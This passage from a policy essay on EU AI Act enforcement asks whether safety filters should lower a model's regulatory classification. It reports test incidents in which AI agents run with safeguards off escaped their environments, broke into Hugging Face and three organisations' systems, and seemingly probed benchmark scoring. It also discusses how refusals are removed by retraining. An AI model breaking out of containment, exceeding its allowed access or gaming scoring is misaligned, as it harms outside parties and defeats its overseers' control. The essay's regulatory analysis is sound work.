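A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for refusing. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

The Commission can act before opening proceedings in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. It can, for example, keep the model off the market, which could worry a provider more than the fine.

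The European Commission hasn't yet publicly used Article 92 against any provider. It describes technical discussions with providers as its first choice for checking compliance, and it is still building the capacity to test models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is preparing its own secure test environments but hasn't given details about which versions it would test there. The AI Office has added 38 staff, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. It also has a lead scientific adviser for model testing and a 60-member scientific panel, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

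So far the Office has mostly asked questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests, so the first requests more likely went out on 24 August than on 29 August, the date Mondaq gives. According to Nemko Digital, the questions cover how providers protect models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access outside evaluators get, and what providers do about the evaluators' recommendations. A full answer about access should show whether evaluators received any version without safeguards. If the answers are insufficient, the Office has its first ground for an evaluation under Article 92.

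### A helpful-only model is worth stealing

A skilled group that steals a model's ordinary weights can remove the refusals with little effort, so stealing a helpful-only version would save it only some work. The helpful-only version is more valuable to someone without the skills or hardware to run stolen weights, because they could use it on the developer's own computers with just an evaluator's password. Developers therefore need to protect evaluators' accounts as carefully as the weights. Charnock and colleagues also consider whether a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack.

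Their remedies include logs that show who connected and what they did. But the EU regulation lets the Commission require a provider to turn off logging that could track the Commission's tests. Uuk supports this because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model to them. Without those logs, the provider would be less able to notice if an expert misused the model or someone stole the expert's password. The Commission could solve this by keeping its own logs, out of the provider's reach, and having someone other than the testers review them. The Decoder reports that when a journalist asked in May how the Commission would secure its access, a spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics.

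### When tests reached real systems

Testing without safeguards can also harm people outside the test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI had a similar problem in July 2026.

| Tester | Safeguards off | How the agents reached the outside | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Classifiers | AISI had given them live internet access | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
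| OpenAI | Unclear | They exploited an unknown flaw in software that supplied program packages to the test environment | They broke into Hugging Face, which traced about 17,600 actions |
| Anthropic | Unclear | A configuration mistake left a connection to the internet | They entered the systems of three organisations |

In the OpenAI case, whichever safeguards were missing were probably left out by design. The benchmark, ExploitGym, measures how well models exploit software flaws, so a classifier that blocked such work would have made the test pointless. Isolation therefore had to protect the outside world. That is hard in any hacking test, because nobody has yet measured the ability of the models being contained, and in this case the isolation depended on software that the models could break.

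OpenAI was also slow to discover that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack. According to its technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found this out on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A classifier that raised an alarm without blocking anything might have shortened the delay. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Hardwareluxx reports that they were trying to get the benchmark's solutions, but METR concluded from its investigation that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked.

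Anthropic's incidents required much less skill. Claude got into systems that had weak passwords or required no login, and it used no newly discovered flaws. Ordinary safeguards might have stopped some of this, but the direct cause was a connection that should not have existed. Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

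AISI's rate was about one run in 12. The two rates measure different things, since Anthropic looked for access to other organisations' systems across all kinds of tests, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action by agents with an open connection. Still, such a large difference suggests that the connection matters a great deal. AISI's figures cover only runs with the classifiers off, so they can't show how much the missing classifiers contributed. At AISI's rate, a tester who allows live access would have a 92% chance of at least one incident in 30 runs.

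The missing safeguards may have made the harm more likely in all three cases, but it could not have happened without a route to the outside. Turning the safeguards back on would be the wrong remedy, because regulators would lose the measurement they need. AISI's simulated exercises showed that clear instructions also help, but testers shouldn't rely on a model to obey them.

It is unclear how far the AI Act covers such tests. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would do so if a model got out and affected the EU market. On this view, the Commission could act after a breach but might have little power over how a developer isolates its tests beforehand. Punto Informatico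 calls the Commission's action an investigation, but ECO's interview with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen describes only requests for information, with an investigation possible later.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in early November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups ask the European Council, made up of the leaders of the EU's member states, to ensure full enforcement of the rules. The groups want the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step available, from evaluations to fines and removal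 from the market.

### What safe testing requires, and who can do it

The precautions should depend on the test. Testing an agent that writes software exploits calls for stricter precautions than testing a model that answers written questions on a disconnected computer, because only the agent can attack someone.

| Test without safeguards | Main danger | Precautions | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
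| Written exam without tools | Theft or misuse of the model | Disconnected computer, few named users, encrypted storage | Most developers, including small ones |
| Experts using the model with web search | Misuse or leaks by the people involved | Vetted experts, complete logs, accounts that expire | Large developers and specialist evaluators |
| Agents that attack software | Harm to outside systems | No route to the internet, an environment that hackers have tried to break, live monitoring by people who can stop the run | A few large developers and government institutes |

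OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI are among the most experienced testers, and all three had incidents in the last category, so experience isn't enough. Someone independent should inspect the test environment before the first run, and the tester should have a plan for warning outsiders quickly if something gets through. If a test needs the internet, the tester can copy the necessary websites into the closed environment or allow connections only to a short list of addresses.

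Small developers would struggle with the harder tests. Charnock and colleagues warn that even leading companies may lack staff with the experience or time to secure deeper access for evaluators, and a company with 30 employees has far fewer people to spare. Such a company could run the written exams itself and pay a specialist to test its model's hacking ability. It could also let the specialist retrain the model through an API, so it never has to make or store a helpful-only version.

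The fines would also affect small companies more. The €15 million maximum applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 million could in principle be fined one and a half times its annual turnover for refusing access. Such a company may also lack the computers to meet the minimum speeds the Commission can set. The Commission could instead run a copy of the weights in its own test environment once that is ready, but the company would have to trust the Commission with its most valuable asset.

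## Should any safeguard be allowed to lower a model's classification?

In the EU, the Commission's guidelines don't let safeguards keep a model out of the regulated category, but the guidelines aren't binding, and lawmakers elsewhere can still choose. A developer with excellent filters might reasonably want its filters to count, since testing without safeguards costs money and creates dangers. The choice depends mostly on how easily a safeguard can be removed and on who would notice its removal.

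### The case against credit

Outsiders can get past a model's safeguards even without its weights. Some developers let customers retrain a hosted model on their own examples, and Bowen and colleagues cite research in which attackers readily got past the moderation on such services. Bowen and colleagues also found that in early 2025 Google's cloud platform let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the training data, so customers could easily train the refusals away. Attack methods that researchers develop on open-weight models can also work on closed ones, so a closed model's safeguards can weaken even if its developer changes nothing.

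Stolen weights come without the filters, and a company that keeps a version without safeguards for research gives thieves a second target.

The provider can also relax the safeguards itself. Anthropic and OpenAI each already sell a model with two levels of safeguards, and a company may loosen its filters because customers complain about refusals. Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, lets each customer choose between a "strict" setting and a more permissive one. If the law lowered a model's classification because of the strict setting, a customer could remove the reason for the lower classification by choosing the permissive setting.

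Lowering a model's classification because of its safeguards would also end the duties that keep those safeguards working. Providers in the EU's systemic-risk category must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. If a regulator removed a model from the category because the provider had shown that its filters were excellent, only lighter duties on documentation and copyright would remain. The exemption would be justified only while the provider kept testing the filters, reporting their failures and guarding the weights against theft, but the provider would no longer have to do any of this. The filters could then get worse without anyone having a duty to find out. If someone did find out, the model would return to the category, and the provider could repair the filters and apply to leave again.

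The circularity doesn't prove that an exempt provider would neglect its filters, since it would still have customers and a reputation to protect. Conditions on the exemption could also help. For example, when the European Commission accepts a provider's arguments against classification, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. But a provider that has stopped trying to break its own filters may be slow to learn that they no longer work. A regulator could require the provider to keep testing them, but that would keep part of the duties in place.

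### The case for credit

People are harmed by what they and others can get a model to do, and a version that never leaves the developer's computers helps nobody do harm. Of the developers, Cohere explains this view best in its framework. It judges the likelihood and severity of each harm in the setting where customers use the model. It rates the severity of malware as high to very high but its likelihood as low among business customers, because employers usually control how staff use company tools. Cohere adds that the risks would differ if the same models were used in a consumer chatbot.

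Cohere also criticises the practice of calling a model unacceptable once it reaches some catastrophic capability. In its view, studies of biological risk look at access to information but leave out the other steps in making a weapon, and don't systematically compare language models with the internet. Its framework covers the company's own release decisions and does not discuss legal classification, but the argument applies there too. If the same weights pose different risks in a bank and in a public chatbot, a single legal label will be wrong for at least one of them.

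The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy think tank, also asked the AI Office in its *Response by the Centre for Information Policy (CIPL)* (2024) to let the practices in its code depend on context- or product-specific risk assessments. Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, rates a model "low" for weapons risk if it does not respond to weapons queries. Read literally, this lets a model reach the lowest level by refusing. But Microsoft also commits to bringing out a model's full ability, so it may not intend that reading.

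This side can also draw on the text of the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk partly by a model's impact on the EU market, through its reach or its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A provider could argue that a well-filtered product has few such effects. Opponents can reply that the same definition ties the risk to high-impact capabilities, and that jailbreaks are easy to foresee.

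Testing a model without the safeguards it ships with may also put it in too strict a category. The hypothetical model described earlier solves 58 of 100 dangerous tasks without safeguards, but only 2 when customers make plain requests to the released version. If the filters keep working, its provider pays to meet requirements designed for a danger that customers don't encounter.

Ignoring safeguards also weakens the incentive to build them, because a developer that spends heavily on filters ends up in the same category as one that spends nothing. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry response to the draft EU guidelines, similarly argued that adding the computing used for modifications to a model's total could lead companies to avoid minor safety changes to stay below the threshold. That effect is probably small, because if safety training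 added 1% to the total, it would matter only for models already within about 1% of the threshold. Even after classification, a provider keeps much of the incentive to build safeguards, because it can still use them to justify a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

A weakness of Cohere's position is that the low likelihood of misuse depends on many customers' own controls, which a regulator would find hard to check. Customers can run Cohere's models on their own servers, where the company has no access to their data, and it tells them that monitoring is their responsibility. Cohere's release rule requires a new model to show no significant regression from earlier ones, so a model with the same refusal rate as its predecessor but much more knowledge of weapons could pass.

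METR's December 2025 survey found capability thresholds in nine of twelve developers' published policies, with Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA the exceptions. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes companies adding safeguards when a system has reached a threshold and could enable serious harm without them. On that description, developers judge how dangerous a system would be without safeguards.

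The case for credit is stronger for defences that the provider doesn't control. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that the set of models needing regulation could change as society's defences improve. For example, a given level of hacking ability would do less damage if software companies repaired flaws within hours. Ending one provider's duties wouldn't stop those repairs, so crediting them isn't circular. A legislator could credit such defences by raising the threshold for every model.

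### What it costs to undo each safeguard

The objections to letting safeguards lower a model's classification apply more to some safeguards than to others. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), developers judge safeguards, both individually and as a system, partly by how easily people can get around them. This table lists safeguards roughly in order of how much work they take to undo, starting with the least.

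| Safeguard | What the provider would do to undo it | What someone with the weights would do |
|---|---|---|
| Account rules | Approve more customers | Nothing, because the rules stay on the provider's servers |
| Classifiers | Change a setting | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Refusal training | Retrain briefly, or use a helpful-only version | Retrain briefly or remove the refusal pattern, sometimes in minutes |
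| Removal of knowledge after training | Use a copy from before the removal | Retrain, usually for several hundred steps at most |
| Data never trained on | Collect the missing material and train on it | The same, or supply documents with each question |

The order would be less clear for an ordinary customer, who might find faking an identity easier or harder than finding a jailbreak.

Retraining can also distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one. Dombrowski and colleagues undid Llama's refusals by training it on harmless conversations. These taught it nothing about weapons, so whatever it knew about them was already in the weights. An ability is hidden if training that doesn't teach it can bring it back, and missing if someone has to supply the knowledge.

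On this test, account rules, classifiers and refusal training hide a model's abilities without removing them. The same is true of the methods O'Brien and colleagues tried for removing knowledge after training. Only their filtering of the training data left the model without the knowledge.

Whether an ability is missing is still a matter of degree, since a capable model can learn virology from enough textbooks. A regulator could estimate the degree by comparing training costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that teaching virology to a similar model that never learned it costs €200,000. If restoring the ability in the filtered model costs €180,000, it was almost entirely missing, but if restoring it costs €2,000, most of it was already there.

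### Should only missing knowledge count?

One proposal is to lower a model's classification only for excluding data from its training. The argument for this is that stolen weights don't contain what the model never learned, and the provider can't add that knowledge by changing a setting.

However, because the proposal is a rule about methods, a developer could claim credit for a filter that left the ability largely in place, as OpenAI's did in gpt-oss. A developer would get no credit for a future technique that removed knowledge after training as durably as a successful filter. The rule should instead depend on results, so that a low score counts if testers who can retrain the model have tried to restore the ability at a reasonable cost and failed.

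In this form, the proposal gives safeguards hardly any credit. If an ability is missing, the helpful-only version also scores badly, and the model falls below the threshold without a special rule. The extra step of trying to restore the ability could only raise a filtered model's score.

Testers should give the model web search and relevant documents during the attempt. Even a successful filter would mainly affect tiers based on one kind of danger, such as biology, because the EU's category depends on general ability.

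### The comparison with chemicals

EU chemicals law also separates a substance's hazards from the measures that protect people against them. Under the rules reproduced in REACH Online's *Steps of a chemical safety assessment*, a manufacturer first assesses the substance's hazards to health and the environment. The manufacturer must also assess exposure and risk only if the substance meets the criteria for certain hazard classes, or persists and builds up in living things. The exposure assessment covers conditions of use and protective measures. In a flow chart from the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA (2011), the manufacturer repeats the assessment if the risk isn't controlled.

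Gloves and ventilation help show that a use of a substance is safe, but they don't change the substance's hazard class. Classification also triggers duties of its own, which ECHA's *Introductory Guidance on the CLP Regulation* (2019) covers. The EU's AI rules follow nearly the same order, classifying a model by its capability and then imposing a duty to reduce the risk.

Chemicals law makes an exception that resembles the distinction between hidden and missing abilities. REACH Online's *Specific cases requiring further evaluation* reproduces an article that requires companies to take account of "conclusive scientific experimental data" that a substance is not biologically available, meaning that the body can't take it up. Such a substance may contain something toxic in a form that never reaches the organs. The AI equivalent would be knowledge that nobody can get out of the weights. A filter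 that has only survived a few weeks of attacks would not meet this demanding standard of proof.

Lawyers still disagree about which hazards belong to the substance itself. In 2019 the European Commission classified titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled as a powder with at least 1% fine particles. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022. According to its press release, which Chemycal reproduces, classification as a carcinogen may depend only on "properties which a substance has in and of itself". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) reports that the higher court upheld the annulment because of flaws in the assessment of a scientific study. The higher court did not examine the General Court's point about intrinsic properties.

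Refusal training doesn't stop a model from being dangerous in and of itself, to borrow the General Court's phrase, because retraining the model to stop refusing adds no dangerous knowledge. A provider could argue that a model which becomes dangerous only after someone retrains it isn't dangerous in and of itself. That would be a good argument if the retraining had to teach the model the dangerous knowledge, such as virology.

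The comparison with chemicals has limits. Attackers work hard to get past an AI model's filters, whereas nobody tries to defeat a worker's protective gloves, so the case for ignoring protection at the first stage is stronger for AI. But chemicals law has many hazard classes with different consequences, while the EU's systemic-risk category is all or nothing. Over-classifying a model can therefore have worse consequences than putting one extra warning on a label. BfR's *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide’s classification as “probably carcinogenic when inhaled”*, from Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, notes that a risk assessment always considers exposure as well as hazard. Classification by hazard is reasonable only if a proper risk assessment follows.

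### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows when credit would be worth giving. Let *C* be the cost of the duties over a year and *p* the chance that the safeguard is absent or defeated during that year. Let *D* be the harm that the duties would avert in that case. Exempting the model saves *C* and gives up *p* × *D* on average, so a regulator should credit the safeguard only if

p × D < C, which is the same as p < C ÷ D.

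*D* is smaller than the total harm because it includes only the harm the duties would prevent. If losing the safeguard would lead to €2.5 billion of harm on average, and the duties would prevent a fifth of it, *D* is €500 million. All the figures here are invented.

| Cost of the duties (C) | Harm the duties would avert (D) | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million | €10 million | 50% |
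| €5 million | €50 million | 10% |
| €5 million | €500 million | 1% |
| €5 million | €5 billion | 0.1% |
| €20 million | €500 million | 4% |

For an open-weight model with refusal training, *p* is close to 1, because people publish altered copies within days. The rule then becomes *D* < *C*, so the model deserves an exemption only if the duties would cost more than the harm they prevent. The same would be true without refusal training.

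For a closed model, *p* is lower but very hard to estimate. Suppose each serious attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bypassing the safeguards, and 500 of them try in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. To keep that below 1%, each attacker's chance would have to be at most about 1 in 50,000. Testers would need about 150,000 independent attempts without a success to show this with 95% confidence, and even then they would have tested only the tricks they knew. A single jailbreak might unlock only a few answers and so not cause the full harm, but accounting for this would complicate the estimate without making it easier to check.

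Several layers of safeguards lower *p* less than they seem to. If account rules, classifiers and refusals fail independently 30%, 10% and 20% of the time, all three fail together only 0.6% of the time, which is below the 1% limit. But someone who steals the weights can defeat all three. If the chance of theft is 1%, the total rises to about 1.6%, which is above the limit. Too few thefts of leading models are known to estimate the rate reliably. The chance that the provider will relax its own filters depends on business decisions it may not have made yet.

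The calculation also illustrates the circularity. The decision should depend on *p* after the exemption, but tests can only measure it beforehand. Suppose *D* is €500 million and *p* is 0.5% while the duties apply. The expected loss is then €2.5 million, and the model qualifies for the exemption. If the exemption leads the provider to cut back its testing and *p* rises to 2%, the expected loss becomes €10 million, twice the cost of the duties, and the model no longer qualifies.

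Regulators couldn't easily put such a rule into law because it depends on estimates of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a model's risk is harder to evaluate than its capabilities. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) adds that no major framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify it.

The rule still helps locate the disagreement. Someone who shares Cohere's doubts about catastrophic harm would choose a low *D*, and if *D* were €10 million, a filter that fails four times in ten would be good enough. Someone who takes a *D* of €5 billion seriously would need a filter that fails less than once in a thousand years. The two could agree about how well filters work and still reach opposite answers. But if the sceptic is right, crediting filters is an odd remedy, because a low *D* is a reason to reduce the duties for every model, including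 those with poor filters.

### Intermediate designs

A regulator could exempt a model for six months at a time and test its safeguards again before each renewal. This would limit how long a failure goes unnoticed, but six months is long enough for a jailbreak to spread widely. If the safeguards have a 1% chance of failing each month, the chance of a failure within six months is nearly 6%. Shorter periods would reduce the risk, but the repeated testing would soon cost about as much as complying with the duties the exemption removes.

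Another design exempts a model made by adding safeguards to one that has already been through the full process. The third draft of the EU code had an exemption for "safely derived models", which could include a model whose provider had only added or improved safety measures. The original model stayed in the category, so the exemption didn't depend on safeguards alone. The final code replaced this with the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. The industry response in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* proposed loosening the draft so that a derived model need only match the original in most categories of general ability, instead of scoring no higher on any benchmark. Its suggested categories included autonomy and advanced software engineering. A model that improved in just those two could pass, although they are the abilities that matter most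 for hacking.

The most promising design classifies a model by its results without safeguards and scales some of the duties to how well the safeguards perform in tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows the right order for this, with separate steps for inherent risk, mitigations, remaining risk and the decision to accept that risk. ACM Europe TPC (2024), the European policy committee of a computing society, proposed something similar for the EU code. It wanted the Commission to specify which processes are compulsory and which are optional at each risk level, taking account of both probability and impact.

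The duties that keep the safeguards working should not shrink. One possible division is:

| Duty | With strong, tested safeguards | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Unchanged | A thief gets past the filters |
| Attacking the safeguards to test them | Unchanged | The lighter duties depend on the results |
| Reporting serious incidents | Unchanged | Incidents show that a safeguard has failed |
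| Retesting full ability after minor updates | Less often | A small gain in ability matters less while the filters hold |
| Routine updates to the full risk report | Less often | The report changes little if the model and safeguards haven't |

This division removes most of the circularity. Suppose the fixed duties cost €2 million of the €5 million and avert €400 million of the harm, while the flexible ones cost €3 million and avert €100 million. Under the break-even rule, the regulator can relax the flexible duties when *p* is below 3%, but should drop the fixed ones only when it is below 0.5%. The provider also keeps testing its safeguards, so the regulator can see if *p* rises.

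Regulators would need evidence in a standard form, and they could start from OpenAI's internal procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the company's safeguards report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well it worked in tests, and the risk that remains. A regulator could ask for the same report and have outsiders attack the safeguards before it relaxes any requirements.

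Scaled duties would take a lot of work to administer. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's risk levels for AI systems as assessed in the abstract by legislators and the Commission, with a few concrete exceptions. To scale duties, the AI Office would have to assess each model's safeguards concretely, and again whenever they changed, while it is still building its capacity to test. Large providers could also afford better evidence than small ones and might get lighter duties as a result. Scaling would not help a provider that mainly objects to having its model on a public list of models with systemic risk, because the model would stay on the list.

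The lighter duties also need a way to end quickly. The full duties could return automatically when someone demonstrates a reliable way past the safeguards, or when the provider loosens them or publishes the weights. The provider could ask for the lighter duties again once outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards were fixed, but not after publishing the weights, unless the published model lacked the ability.
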